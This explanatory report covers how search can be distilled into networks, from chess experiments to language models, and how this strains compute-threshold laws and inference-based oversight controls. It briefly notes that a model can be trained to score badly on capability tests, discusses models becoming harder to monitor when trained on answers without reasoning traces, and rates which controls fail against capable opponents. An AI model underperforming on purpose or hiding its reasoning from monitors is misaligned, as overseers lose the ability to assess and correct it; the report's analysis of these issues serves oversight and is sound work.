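A chess experiment measured how much of a search one round of distillation can capture. In *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024) trained a network with 270 million weights to predict the evaluations of the chess engine Stockfish 16. They had Stockfish spend 50 milliseconds on each legal move in every position from 10 million human games on the website Lichess. This produced 15.3 billion evaluations, which would take a single copy of the engine about 24 years.

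To choose a move, the program runs the network once for each legal move and plays the one with the highest predicted chance of winning. It reached a rating of 2,895 against people in fast games on Lichess, which Ruoss and colleagues describe as grandmaster level. It was rated only 2,299 against other programs, and received the same rating in the researchers' own tournament. Stockfish, with the time limit used to produce the training data, was rated 2,711 in that tournament. At that gap, the program would score about 9% of the points against Stockfish.

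Possible reasons for the lower rating against programs are that people tend to resign lost games, that programs may punish tactical mistakes more severely, and that the two groups' ratings may not be comparable. The network also had trouble finishing won games because it gave many winning moves the same score. When its top five moves all looked certain to win, the researchers had Stockfish confirm this and choose among them, so the program still used some search.

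The strongest of these networks now learn from searches guided by other networks. Monroe, Eilender and colleagues (2026), in *Chessformer*, trained a network with 191 million weights on games that Leela Chess Zero, an open-source program modelled on AlphaZero, played against itself, searching 600 nodes per move. The new network uses 7.6 billion operations to choose a move, compared with 427 billion for the 2024 network. In the same tournament, the new network was rated 2,374 and the older one 2,299, a gap only slightly larger than the two margins of error combined. Part of the improvement comes from a design better suited to the chessboard. Monroe and colleagues also found that the strength of the search that produced the games mattered far more than the type of network guiding it.

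A network trained to imitate search may not be the best one for playing without search. Miłosz, Duch and Grabowski give two reasons in *Beyond Search-Imitation* (August 2026). The search's visit counts are only a rough guide to the best move for a player that cannot search. The network also reaches different positions when it plays alone, including ones that result from its own mistakes. They trained the Chessformer network further in several ways, none of which used search.

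| Further training | Puzzles solved | Hard puzzles solved | Change in Elo |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 93.9% | 60.0% | 0 |
| Self-play, highest-rated version | 94.7% | 62.2% | +17 |
| Self-play with a reward for varied moves | 94.9% | 62.3% | −6 |
| Direct training on puzzle solutions | 96.8% | 68.0% | −258 |

The network trained on puzzles solved more puzzles than any other version but lost 730 of 1,000 games against the original. Neither set of test puzzles was in its training data, so memorisation does not explain its puzzle results. It had become better at finding the winning move when one exists, and much worse at the rest of the game. The 17-point gain from self-play is small, and probably somewhat overestimated because it comes from the best of many versions.

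Self-play without search mostly promoted moves that the network already rated highly. In the 390 failed positions where the original network gave the solution a probability below 5%, neither of the two versions that Miłosz and colleagues examined learned to play it. A tree search can find such a move by examining the positions that follow, which is why search is so useful in the training loop. The self-play training lasted only about 2,000 steps, though, and longer training might recover more of these moves.

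### Look-ahead inside the network

A network may still search internally when the tree search around it is removed. Leela's chess networks learn to predict the tree search's visit counts, as *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) explains. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (2024), Jenner, Kapur and colleagues studied one of these networks without its tree search to find out whether it had also learned to consider future moves.

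They selected 22,500 chess puzzles that the network solved and a weaker one did not, and found three kinds of evidence:

- **Important squares:** The network keeps separate internal values for each square of the board. The researchers replaced the values for one square with those from a slightly altered position. When they did this for the square where the player's next move after the opponent's reply would land, the effect was equivalent to lowering the probability of the correct first move from 50% to 13%. Apart from the altered square and the first move's destination, the most influential of the other squares had an effect equivalent to a fall from 50% to 37%.
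- **Information flow:** One part of the network often passed information from the square of that later move to the square of the first move. Setting a single number in this connection to zero, out of about 1.5 million such numbers, had an effect equivalent to a fall from 50% to 18% or lower in more than a tenth of the puzzles.
- **Readable plans:** A simple program that read the network's internal values could identify the player's later move 92% of the time. The same method applied to a network with random weights was right 15% of the time.

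The first two experiments are the stronger evidence because Jenner and colleagues changed the network's internal values and observed the effect on its choice. A program that only reads those values might find information the network does not use. The researchers followed a single line of play and did not test whether the network compares several lines, as a full search would. They also chose positions where look-ahead was especially likely, and drew no direct conclusion about language models.

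A network may also work out a good move and then fail to play it. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, which examined the same network, concludes that learned preferences can override its look-ahead. Miłosz and colleagues describe related work by Sandmann and others in which the middle layers often found the winning move but the final layer favoured a safer one. A targeted change to the network's internal values restored most of those wins. Testing only the moves the network plays would therefore underestimate what it could do after a small modification.

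### The same loop in language models

A developer can apply the loop to a language model by giving it hard problems and a large token budget, keeping the attempts that pass a check, and training a new model on them. Suppose the model solves one kind of problem in 2% of attempts and the check is always correct. Each solution then takes 50 attempts on average. If training on the solutions raised the success rate to 30%, the new model would need three or four attempts on average.

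If the check is imperfect, some wrong answers would pass it and enter the training data. In the earlier example of a hard task with such a check, two thirds of the accepted answers were wrong. Training on those answers would teach the model mistakes that the same check could not detect in the next round.

The developer also has to decide how much of each successful attempt to use. Training on the full reasoning trace teaches the model to reason in a similar way, so a monitor still has text to read. For example, *Mastering Board Games by External and Internal Planning with Language Models* describes training a language model to write out a search tree as text. Training only on questions and final answers teaches the model to skip the reasoning steps. Ord describes this second approach, in which a model such as GPT-4o reasons at length and a new model learns to produce the resulting answer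 without the hidden reasoning.

Ord also describes a less dramatic use of inference during training. A developer could have a reasoning model write many proofs and programs, keep the best, and add them to the pre-training data for the next base model. For essays, where no exact check exists, the model could edit its drafts over several rounds and select the most original and least flawed. It could also remove poor documents from human-written data. This would let companies keep scaling up pre-training if a shortage of good data was holding them back.

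Ord was unsure whether the full loop of search and retraining would work for language models. It might level off quickly, need ever larger networks, take too long per round, or require years of engineering. AlphaGo Zero shows that such a loop can produce very rapid progress, but Go has exact rules and a clear winner in every game.

Ruiloba Portilla looked for signs of the loop in public data. One sign is that developers are training smaller models on more data than the Chinchilla scaling laws recommend. Those laws estimate the model size that gives the best performance for a given amount of training compute. Relative to that size, models have shrunk by a factor of 0.58 a year, halving roughly every 15 months. A smaller model needs more training to reach the same performance but takes less compute to run, which suits a developer that wants to generate a lot of training data.

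The other sign is the falling cost of running models. Ruiloba Portilla estimated that the cost of completing the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, a collection of benchmarks, at a fixed score fell by a median factor of 73 a year. The estimate is very sensitive to the method. An average that gave more weight to the more precise trends produced a factor of 32,000 a year, which dropped to 27 without one score level that the very expensive o1 had distorted.

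Both trends make it cheaper to produce reasoning traces for training, but they do not show that any developer is running a loop in which each model is trained on the previous one's search results. A company would also want small, cheap models to serve its customers, and better hardware lowers costs without any distillation. Ruiloba Portilla calls this evidence circumstantial and says the loop cannot be observed directly in the data. Stronger evidence would be a record of successive models trained this way, with scores at the same inference budget.

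### Consequences for oversight

If distillation works, an ability that first appears in a very expensive run may soon be available to many more people. The table applies several rates of cost decline to the earlier example of a $50,000 task. The two lower rates are the ends of the range that Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues estimated, and the two higher ones come from Ruiloba Portilla's analysis. Ruiloba Portilla also cites an Epoch AI estimate that costs fall by a factor of 9 to 900 per year, with a median of 50.

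| Yearly fall in cost | Cost after one year | Cost after two years | Time until the task costs $50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 times | $10,000 | $2,000 | 4.3 years |
| 10 times | $5,000 | $500 | 3 years |
| 27 times | $1,850 | $69 | 2.1 years |
| 73 times | $685 | $9 | 1.6 years |

These benchmark rates include every cause of falling costs, not just distillation. Some abilities may also be hard to transfer to a small model. Ruiloba Portilla cites research by Huang and others which found that models below a certain size could not learn rare and complex tasks even with unlimited data. But the table still gives a reason to test at high budgets, even when few people can afford them, because the results may show what a cheap model will do a year or two later.

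Testers also need to examine the distilled model itself. The chess network trained on puzzles shows that scores on short, separate problems can rise while performance over a whole task falls. A small model could match its compute-intensive teacher on a benchmark and be much weaker at long projects. Testers could also underestimate a model, since one with a modest score may have an ability that a small change to the network would bring out.

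Monitoring becomes harder if developers train on final answers alone. The original model may have written out every important step in its reasoning trace, while the model trained on its answers gives the same answer with no trace. Long tasks will probably still need written reasoning, because a single forward pass allows only so many sequential steps. A developer can measure the change by testing each new model with its reasoning switched off. If scores on this test rise from one model to the next, the traces have become a less reliable place to look for harmful plans.

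A company could also run the whole loop internally before releasing anything. Ord argues that outsiders might not know how capable the best models had become, so governments and the public would have little time to prepare before a release. A round of distillation might take much less time than the interval between major pre-training runs, and a test just before release would come after all the rounds had finished. By then, employees could be using the new models for research or giving them access to internal systems.

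Ord therefore recommends that companies disclose their current capabilities and their immediate plans for increasing them. For this loop, the most useful figures to disclose would be each model's scores with and without search after every round. A rising score without search would show that the model was learning what search had found, and the remaining gap between the two scores would show how much the next round might add.

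## Laws and safety policies that count only training compute

A government that wants to supervise the most capable AI models has to identify them, preferably before release. Several laws do this with a compute threshold, an amount of training compute above which a developer takes on extra duties. Crossing the threshold marks a model for closer examination but doesn't show that it is dangerous. Developers of smaller models avoid the cost of that examination.

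*Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the European Commission, gives four reasons for basing thresholds on training compute. Training compute correlates with capability, and a developer can estimate it before training starts. Outsiders can check it from hardware records without seeing the model. It also tracks cost, so the duties fall on well-funded companies. The study estimates that a run of 10^25 operations costs roughly $7 million.

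### The rules in force

The EU AI Act has the lowest of the main thresholds. *Article 51*, on the European Commission's website, presumes that a general-purpose model has "high impact capabilities" if its training took more than 10^25 operations. These capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models, and a model that has them is classed as one "with systemic risk". The provider must then evaluate the model, reduce its risks, report serious incidents and protect it against theft and tampering.

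| Rule | Threshold (operations) | Main duties | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, systemic risk | 10^25 | Notification, evaluation, risk reduction, incident reports, security | In force |
| California, SB 53 | 10^26 | Published safety framework, transparency reports, incident reports | In force |
| South Korea, AI Basic Act | 10^26 | Risk assessment and risk management | In force |
| US Executive Order 14110 (2023) | 10^26 | Reports to the federal government | Revoked |

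California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect in January 2026. It counts the compute used in the original training run and in any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification by the developer. It requires a safety framework only from developers with annual revenue above $500 million. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) compared the EU Act, the revoked US order and the UK's non-statutory code of practice, and found that none imposes any duty on inference.

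Company policies that rely on the legal thresholds, such as OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, inherit this gap.

The EU has the strongest enforcement powers of the three. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to evaluate models, restrict their market access and fine providers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million, according to *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026).

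The 10^25 line is only a presumption. A provider can argue that its model lacks the capabilities of the most advanced models despite crossing the line. The Commission can also place a model below the line in the systemic-risk class if its capabilities or impact are equivalent. It could use this power on a model that becomes highly capable through inference, but it would first have to find out about the model.

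### What counts as training

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) explain what the EU count includes. They are not binding, but they set out how the Commission will enforce the law. Providers must generally count all compute that contributes to the model's capabilities before deployment. This covers pre-training, fine-tuning and the generation of synthetic data that isn't public. If a developer generates 100 samples and trains on the best 10, the compute for all 100 counts.

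Providers can leave out compute for safety tests, failed experiments, publicly available synthetic data and auxiliary networks such as reward models. They can also leave out the compute for training a "parent" model whose outputs they use for distillation.

These rules treat the same search very differently depending on what the developer does with the results. For example, pre-training a model with 100 billion weights on 15 trillion tokens takes 9 × 10^24 operations, at 6 operations per weight per token. Suppose the developer then has the model write 10 trillion tokens of attempts at hard problems, at 2 operations per weight per token, and keeps the best 1% for training. The table gives each part of the count in units of 10^24 operations.

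| Use of the attempts | Pre-training | Generating the attempts | Training on the best 1% | Total counted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Train the same model further | 9.0 | 2.0 | 0.06 | 11.1 |
| The same, after publishing the data | 9.0 | left out | 0.06 | 9.1 |
| Train a new model with 20 billion weights | 1.8 | 2.0 | 0.01 | 3.8 |
| Answer customers' questions | 9.0 | left out | none | 9.0 |

Only the first case crosses the EU threshold of 10. In the third, the small model may learn much of what the large model found by searching, but its total is well under half the threshold because the large model's training doesn't count. In the last, the developer runs the same search for its customers, which adds nothing to the total.

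Erben and colleagues had argued against counting most synthetic data, because the same data can serve several models and the compute behind one useful example depends on how many others the developer rejected. The Commission's choice is better for oversight because it counts much of the compute in the search-and-retrain loop described in the previous section.

The count is also approximate. Providers may use any method they judge accurate to within 30%, so a developer that reports 9 × 10^24 in good faith may have used 1.17 × 10^25. Nobody outside the company routinely checks. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) describes an open letter to EU leaders whose signatories, including the computer scientist Stuart Russell, point out that the most demanding duties depend on providers' own declarations. They want the EU to build the capacity to verify claims about compute use and test results.

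### Ord's argument

Ord's Forethought essay argues that inference scaling could break the whole approach. It offers a rule of thumb based on the work of Jones and of Villalobos and Atkinson:

effective orders of magnitude = orders of training compute + 0.7 × orders of extra inference compute

A model trained with 10^24 operations is at a tenth of the EU threshold. If its user increases the inference compute by a factor of 10,000, or four orders of magnitude, the rule gives an exponent of 24 + 0.7 × 4 = 26.8. The model would then perform like a normally used model trained with about 6 × 10^26 operations (Ord rounds this to 10^27), which is above every threshold in the table of laws.

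This model would need much less inference to match models trained right at the thresholds. By the same rule, it would need 27 times the normal inference compute to match a model trained with 10^25 operations, and about 720 times to match one trained with 10^26.

Compute limits how widely anyone could use a model this way. If each task takes 720 times as much inference, the same chips can handle only 1/720 as many tasks. Ord therefore expected the first threat to come from people who use far more inference than usual on a few important tasks. The limit offers little protection when a single success is enough to cause the harm, as in an attack on a power grid. Inference is also easier than training to spread across many data centres, so governments would find it harder to detect by monitoring the largest ones.

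Ord's essay describes inference scaling as derailing the current threshold-based approach. *Inference Scaling and AI Governance*, a summary of the same argument published by the research organisation GovAI, makes the milder claim that inference scaling could "potentially undermine" such measures.

### How far the exchange continues

The most detailed reply is Ruiloba Portilla's August 2026 analysis of published benchmark results. It is relevant to a proposal by MIRI's governance team for an international agreement with much lower thresholds than today's laws. The agreement would prohibit training runs above 10^24 operations and post-training above 10^23, and would require approval and oversight for training runs above 10^22. If inference could replace training without limit, a developer could stay under these thresholds and still build the systems that the agreement is meant to prevent.

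Ruiloba Portilla concludes that the evidence slightly weakens Ord's worry. Saving one order of magnitude of training compute took about 1.4 orders of magnitude more inference compute, and scores stopped rising after a certain number of tokens.

The first of these findings is consistent with Ord. If 1.4 orders of magnitude of inference can replace one order of training, each order of inference is worth 1/1.4 = 0.71 orders of training, almost exactly Ord's 0.7. With 10,000 times the inference, the model in Ord's example would reach 24 + 4/1.4 = 26.9 instead of 26.8. But the token counts behind the estimate, as noted earlier, imply that replacing one order of training takes only about 1.16 orders of inference. At that rate, the thresholds would be easier to get around than Ord assumed.

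The disagreement is therefore about the plateau, the point where extra inference stops helping. The next table shows Ord's rate applied to a model trained with 10^24 operations, with the plateau at different points.

| Inference stops helping at | Equivalent training compute | Thresholds matched |
|---|---|---|
| 10 times normal | 5 × 10^24 | none |
| 100 times | 2.5 × 10^25 | EU |
| 1,000 times | 1.3 × 10^26 | EU, California, South Korea |
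| 10,000 times | 6 × 10^26 | EU, California, South Korea |

If extra inference compute stops improving performance at 10 times the normal amount, the laws still work roughly as intended. If it keeps helping up to 1,000 times, a model far below every training-compute threshold can perform like one above them all.

Ord recognised this problem, noting that many methods of using inference reached plateaus and that a model of the GPT-4 generation might waste most of a 100,000-fold increase in inference compute. But Ord expected developers to keep pushing the plateaus back, and pointed out that OpenAI's o3 had used 10,000 times as much compute as o1-mini on a set of abstract puzzles, with scores still rising. That comparison is weak evidence because o3 is a different model and had more training. Ruiloba Portilla's evidence for plateaus has the same weakness, as noted earlier.

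The exchange rate between training and inference compute probably differs from task to task. Villalobos and Atkinson's estimates were far higher for tasks where answers are easy to check. When AISI tested individual models with large inference budgets, every model was still improving on separate hacking tasks at the cap, while most had levelled off on expert questions without feedback. Performance therefore seems to plateau latest in one of the areas that regulators worry about most. These tests can't be used to calculate an exchange rate, however, because the developers don't disclose the models' training compute.

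An experiment to settle the matter would start with a family of models trained in the same way with, say, 10^23, 10^24 and 10^25 operations. Testers would increase each model's inference budget tenfold at a time until its score stopped rising, then record whether it had caught up with the next model. The tests would need to include repeated sampling with selection, which Ruiloba Portilla left out, and tasks in areas such as hacking and biology. Testers would also need to repeat the experiment with newer training methods. Ruiloba Portilla found too little public data to tell whether returns were diminishing more slowly over time or whether the exchange rate was changing.

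### Three gaps in the present rules

*The Inference Gap*, a paper by Luiz Felipe Caparelli Piochi presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, identifies three ways in which rules based on training fall short.

- **Threshold decoupling:** a developer can combine a model below the threshold with extended inference and reach the level of the best models without the extra duties.
- **Evaluation staleness:** a safety test at one inference budget doesn't describe the same model at a larger one.
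- **Reasoning opacity:** outside auditors often can't see the reasoning trace, and a trace they can see may not reflect what produced the answer.

DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese reasoning model, is the example of the first gap. It matched the reported performance of OpenAI's o1 after training with about 3.5 × 10^24 operations, roughly a third of the EU threshold. A model below the threshold can therefore be among the best of its time. The example doesn't show how much inference contributed to R1's performance, because R1 also benefited from efficient training methods and reinforcement learning.

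Officials have begun to pay attention to the third gap. Uuk reports that in November 2026 the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents and about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor.

According to *The Inference Gap*, agents widen all three gaps because one task can involve hundreds of model calls. The paper describes a hypothetical hacking agent built on a model below the threshold. The model looks safe when tested alone at a standard budget. But with tools to run code and look up newly published security flaws, it can list a target's weak points and try them one after another.

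The paper adds that the combined inference can far exceed the model's training compute, which is true of a popular model's total use but not of an ordinary task. With Ord's round figures, 300 calls of 100,000 tokens each would take 3 × 10^19 operations, about 300,000 times less than pre-training. A rule that added one task's inference compute to the training compute would therefore change almost nothing. To have an effect, the rule would have to compare inference compute with the normal amount for such a task, as Ord's formula does.

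Piochi proposes three additions to the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models. Providers would declare the largest reasoning budget per call, run dangerous-capability tests at the largest budget they offer, and keep full reasoning traces for high-risk uses. None of these requires a scientific breakthrough. However, the declaration wouldn't capture an agent's total reasoning, since an agent can make hundreds of calls that each stay within the limit. Piochi acknowledges that the proposals don't cover distillation, and that someone who publishes a model's weights can only advise users on budgets.

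### Thresholds as a first filter

Few of the critics want to abolish thresholds. Ansari considers them necessary but insufficient, a way to pick out models that may be highly capable before other methods are used. The main argument for this view is that a threshold can apply before a model exists, when its capabilities can't yet be tested. A provider that plans a training run above 10^25 operations must notify the Commission within two weeks of knowing that it will exceed that threshold, which can be before training begins.

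Ansari also cites work by Pistillo and Villalobos on four ways to stay below a threshold: fine-tuning a smaller model, reusing parts of existing models, expanding a model, and using more inference than usual. The European Commission's guidelines partly close off the first three, because they require providers to count the compute used for fine-tuning and for training any existing weights they build in. Extra inference requires no additional training, so it does not add to the total.

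Erben and colleagues consider inference by users outside the scope of a threshold aimed at developers, because it happens "downstream". That division was reasonable when customers added search to a finished model themselves. It fits current models less well, because the developer trains the model to reason at length, decides how many tokens it may use and often runs it on its own computers.

They recommended raising the EU threshold to 10^26 so that regulators with limited staff could concentrate on the 10 to 20 most advanced models. In April, Bertuzzi (2026) reported in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that tens of models were likely to pass 10^25 within months, and that the Commission hadn't committed to a change despite requests from experts and governments. Raising the threshold would reduce the regulator's workload, but more models that rely on inference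 for their capability would fall below it. A model trained with just under 10^26 operations would escape the presumption, and at Ord's rate it could match one trained with 10^27 by using 27 times the normal inference.

The European Parliament adopted changes to the EU AI Act, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, in June 2026. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, calls them "more cosmetic than real". They did not amend Article 51. Its consolidated text from 27 July still sets the training-compute threshold at 10^25 floating-point operations and does not mention inference.

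### Proposed repairs

**A lower threshold for models trained to reason.** Ord suggests keeping the main threshold at 10^26 and adding a second, perhaps at 10^24, for models whose post-training lets them benefit from a lot of inference. This would cover DeepSeek-R1 and still allow notification before release. The main difficulty is deciding which models the lower threshold should cover. Most leading models now reason at length, so it could become the general threshold and bring in far more models than a regulator can examine.

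A developer could also release a model without that post-training and leave the work to others. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a company that modifies someone else's model normally becomes a provider only if it uses more than a third of the original training compute. Post-training took about 20% of R1's compute, or about a quarter of what the earlier stages used. An outside company that did the same work on a downloaded model would fall below the one-third limit.

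A law could impose duties on any model that reaches a set score on capability tests, for example in hacking or biology. Such a law would target the abilities that cause concern, whether they come from training, inference or distillation. Erben and colleagues list several problems: scores vary with the wording of the prompt, a developer can train a model to score badly, and a model that fails a test may still have the ability.

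The hardest problem here is that the result depends on the token budget. The model in the earlier hacking example succeeded in 41% of runs with 50 million tokens and might reach the 50% danger level at around 400 million. Whether it was regulated would depend on the budget in the law, which would have to be updated as prices fell.

The EU already has the legal basis for such a trigger, because Article 51 allows the Commission to classify models using benchmarks and other indicators, but the Commission has not treated developing them as urgent. LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026) reports that an internal Commission note from February listed a review of the compute threshold among the year's priorities and the criteria for systemic risk among the items to postpone.

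Duties could instead apply to a company as a whole once its spending on AI research passes a set amount. Denain and Wu found that OpenAI's final training runs took only about a tenth of its research compute in 2024. Total spending would therefore include experiments, synthetic data and internal search that a count of one model's training compute can miss. The company would then have to manage the risks of all its systems, including unreleased ones, at whatever inference budgets its staff use. SB 53's revenue test is a small step in this direction, but it applies only to companies that have trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10^26 operations.

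The main difficulty is that outsiders can make a published model more capable by running it with a large inference budget. A small firm or criminal group that did this would spend little on research, so it would stay below any threshold set for the biggest developers. Rules on developers could require safety tests at large inference budgets before the weights are published, but they couldn't limit how much compute anyone uses afterwards.

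## Limits on inference compute as a means of control

A system that needs a lot of inference compute has to use somebody's computers each time it works on a task. A company that runs a model for customers can count the tokens, stop a task when it reaches a limit, and cut off a customer. Overseers can therefore restrict abilities that depend on heavy inference, regardless of how much compute was used to train the model.

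### What a token cap can stop

Suppose a model can carry out one harmful task in 2,000 tokens and another only with 30 million. A cap of 10 million tokens per task blocks the second and still allows nearly all ordinary work. No practical cap blocks the first, because many ordinary answers are just as long. The ability to do the first task is in the weights, so the company has to train it away, filter requests and answers, or withdraw the model. A long run also gives the company time to notice a problem and intervene, while a short answer is finished in seconds.

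The larger figure comes from AISI's simulated attack on a company network, which no model completed with fewer than 30 million tokens. A cap of 10 million would have stopped every successful run. But caps go out of date as models become more efficient. On AISI's separate hacking tasks, the newest model needed about 75% fewer tokens per solved task than the oldest. The same saving would cut the network attack to 7.5 million tokens, below the cap.

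### Fewer copies and higher prices

The number of copies of a model that a fixed stock of chips can run at once is

copies = total compute per second / compute per second for each copy

A developer can move its training chips to serving customers as soon as training ends, so a model that needs little inference could start work everywhere at once. If those chips can run a million copies at the normal rate, they can run only 10,000 when every task needs 100 times the usual compute. Ord argues in his Forethought essay that inference scaling would therefore soften the impact of a new model.

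*Inference Scaling and AI Governance* adds that the extra compute might slow the systems' work instead of reducing the number of copies. It cites an estimate by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that AI systems work 10 to 100 times as fast as people. If they had to reason 100 times as long, they would work at between a tenth of human speed and human speed.

The 1% figure holds only if every task needs the extra compute. If only one task in a hundred needs it, the average compute per task roughly doubles, and the chips can still do about half as many tasks as before.

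Price can limit use in a similar way. Suppose a system does work that would cost $500 a day in wages, and it costs $50 a day to run with normal inference. With 100 times the inference, it would cost $5,000 a day, ten times the wage. Few employers would buy it, but researchers could study it and governments could see it demonstrated before it had much effect on the economy.

Falling costs would limit how long this lasts. If the cost of a given ability falls five- to tenfold a year, the system would cost no more than the worker after 12 to 17 months. The hundredfold reduction in copies would disappear in two to three years, or sooner if the developer bought more chips.

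High prices also restrain a developer less than its customers. Epoch AI noted in its 2023 report that AI companies might use costly, amplified versions of their models to speed up their own research. Developing the next model sooner could be worth far more to them than the wages saved.

### Stolen and published weights

Someone who steals a model's weights avoids the cost of training but still has to pay for inference. In Ord's round figures, pre-training takes 10^25 operations, and generating ten billion ordinary answers takes the same amount. A thief who served that many answers would avoid half of the total compute. If each answer needed 100 times as much inference, the theft would save only about 1% of the total.

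The result is very different for a thief with a few important tasks. A thousand answers at 10,000 times the normal compute take 10^22 operations, so stealing the weights saves 99.9% of the total compute. *Inference Scaling and AI Governance* recognises this problem and concludes that inference scaling would only "somewhat" reduce the value of securing weights. It also warns that more models could become capable enough to help someone acquire chemical or biological weapons.

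The same reasoning applies to open-weight models, which anyone can download. Those that need a lot of inference are less attractive to users who want to run them at scale, and spread dangerous abilities less widely. This protection weakens as inference costs fall, because everyone who has a copy can afford longer runs on the same weights. High inference costs are therefore a poor reason to relax security or to publish a model without testing it at large inference budgets.

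### Better answers for those who pay more

When an AI's ability depends on inference compute, customers with more money can get better answers. Ord pointed out in an early 2025 Forethought essay that OpenAI already charged ten times as much for the version that used the most inference compute. Until then, nearly everyone could get the same quality of AI assistance for a dollar a day.

The advantage of more inference compute depends on the task. Extra tokens in a single run barely raised scores on the medical benchmark HealthBench but helped substantially with hacking. As prices fall, wealthy customers can afford still longer runs, so the gap between them and other users may shift to harder problems rather than close.

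This inequality helps oversight in one way, because fewer people can afford the largest runs and a provider therefore has fewer customers to check. But those customers include states and well-funded criminals, and an average run in AISI's March hacking tests cost only about $10.

### Which controls exist today

Ansari's September 2026 taxonomy is the most detailed survey of possible controls. It covers twenty mechanisms: six for monitoring, seven for verification and seven for enforcement. For fifteen of them, at least one major provider already uses the underlying technology in production. Two need further integration, two need more research, and one is speculative. The evidence comes mainly from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Amazon documentation as of May 2026.

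A mechanism can have a commercial basis without being an effective safeguard. Ansari also rated each of the twenty mechanisms against opponents with different resources and roles, and the table shows how many were adequate against two of those roles.

| Opponent's resources | Against a user of someone else's service | Against whoever runs the model |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 13 | 9 |
| Medium | 6 | 2 |
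| High (a state) | 3 | 0 |

Nearly all the mechanisms rely on the company that runs the model to report honestly and enforce the rules. A state running its own models on its own computers can ignore them. Against such a state, 17 mechanisms were inadequate and three were partly effective: sealed hardware that certifies what it runs, cryptographic signatures on a model's actions, and rate limits. Rate limits help only if the state needs a commercial platform to operate at a large scale.

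These ratings are one author's judgement. A second rater checked the readiness of seven mechanisms, agreed on five and was one step more cautious about the other two. Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance and equals 1 when agreement is perfect, was 0.74 when near misses counted as partial agreement and 0.53 when they did not. Adopting the second rater's view of the two disputed mechanisms would reduce the number with a commercial basis from fifteen to thirteen. The second rater did not check the ratings against different opponents.

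### Metering and budget caps

Usage metering is the most mature of these controls because providers need it for billing. Each response comes with a record of the tokens the model read and wrote, and the major providers count hidden reasoning tokens separately. A regulator could ask for totals by customer without requiring new technology.

Providers also limit how fast customers can use their models. According to Ansari, Anthropic's lowest paid tier allowed 30,000 input tokens a minute and its highest up to 10 million. If every token counted as input, a task of 50 million tokens would take at least 28 hours at the lowest limit and 5 minutes at the highest. These limits manage capacity and discourage abuse, but they don't stop a customer from running a very long task.

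A safety cap would set a total budget and require approval to exceed it:

1. The provider gives each customer a default budget that covers ordinary work.
2. The software adds up the tokens from all attempts, agents and calls that belong to the customer's task.
3. The task pauses when it reaches the budget.
4. An automated check or a member of staff considers who the customer is and what the work is for, then approves a larger budget or ends the task.

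The second step is hard because a provider sees separate calls and may not know which ones belong together. A limit on each account's total use over a day or a week is easier to enforce but would interrupt large companies that run many harmless tasks.

Providers already raise limits for some customers. OpenAI's usage tiers, for example, depend partly on how much a customer has paid, with thresholds from $5 to $1,000. Payment history shows that a customer can pay, but it is little evidence of what the work is for.

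Reviewing the purpose of each request for a larger compute budget would take staff time. If a provider handled 100,000 agent tasks a day and 200 needed larger budgets, reviews of five minutes each would take about 17 hours. At ten million tasks a day and the same rate of requests, the provider would need around 200 full-time reviewers. A practical system would probably let software approve moderate increases and reserve human review for the largest.

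### Customer checks by cloud providers

A cap works better if the provider knows who the customer is. Banks have to verify this under "know your customer" rules, and some researchers have proposed the same duty for companies that rent out computing power. AI providers already link requests to accounts, and some ask for identity documents in certain cases, but these measures are less thorough than banks' checks.

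In January 2024, the US Commerce Department proposed that cloud providers verify the identity of foreign customers. AGORA's *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)* lists the rule as not enacted. The government has nevertheless made customer checks a condition of some chip export licences, according to Morgan Lewis' *Key US Export Controls Considerations for Global Data Center Projects* (2026). The Cloud Security Act, a bill introduced in June, would let cloud providers report suspected misuse to the Commerce Department, as *US Cloud Bill Targets China AI Loophole* (2026) reports.

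A stronger rule took effect on 19 November 2026. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that suppliers now need a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if they know it will provide significant compute to companies based, or whose ultimate parent is based, in China, Macau or other countries under a US arms embargo. The threshold is 12 million units of total processing performance (TPP), and linked data centres count together. BIS (2026), the Commerce Department's export-control bureau, says the rule aims to stop customers from getting around chip export restrictions by renting computers in third countries.

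Stan (2026) reports in *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* that data centres already serving such customers have 90 days to get a licence, and that recommendation systems for online shops and social media are exempt.

The rule restricts renting large amounts of hardware, but not using a lot of compute on a single task. TPP is a chip's speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each value it processes. At 16 bits, the threshold corresponds to 7.5 × 10^17 operations per second. If the chips achieved a tenth of that speed while running a model with a trillion weights, at two operations per weight per token, they could process about 3.2 billion tokens a day, enough for around 65 runs of 50 million tokens. A customer could therefore stay below the threshold and still run a model at the token budgets that worry safety testers.

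*Inference Scaling and AI Governance* predicts that customer checks, data-centre monitoring and chip export controls will become less effective as inference grows in importance, because many more companies can supply it.

### Proof of which model ran

Usage records are useful only if they are accurate. A provider could run a cheaper model than it claims, or charge for reasoning tokens that the model never produced. *One Token Is Enough* (2026) cites a test of 31 commercial services offering Meta's Llama models, in which 11 gave answers that did not match those of the published weights. Such mismatches matter for safety as well as billing, because a test of one model is poor evidence about another.

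One way to check is to run the model again. In *DiFR* (2025), the provider and the checker use the same seed, a starting value that determines the random numbers used to choose tokens. The same model should then choose nearly the same tokens both times. Small differences between computers cause some mismatches, but an altered model causes more. With only 300 output tokens, the method almost perfectly distinguished a normal model from one with weights compressed to 4 bits each.

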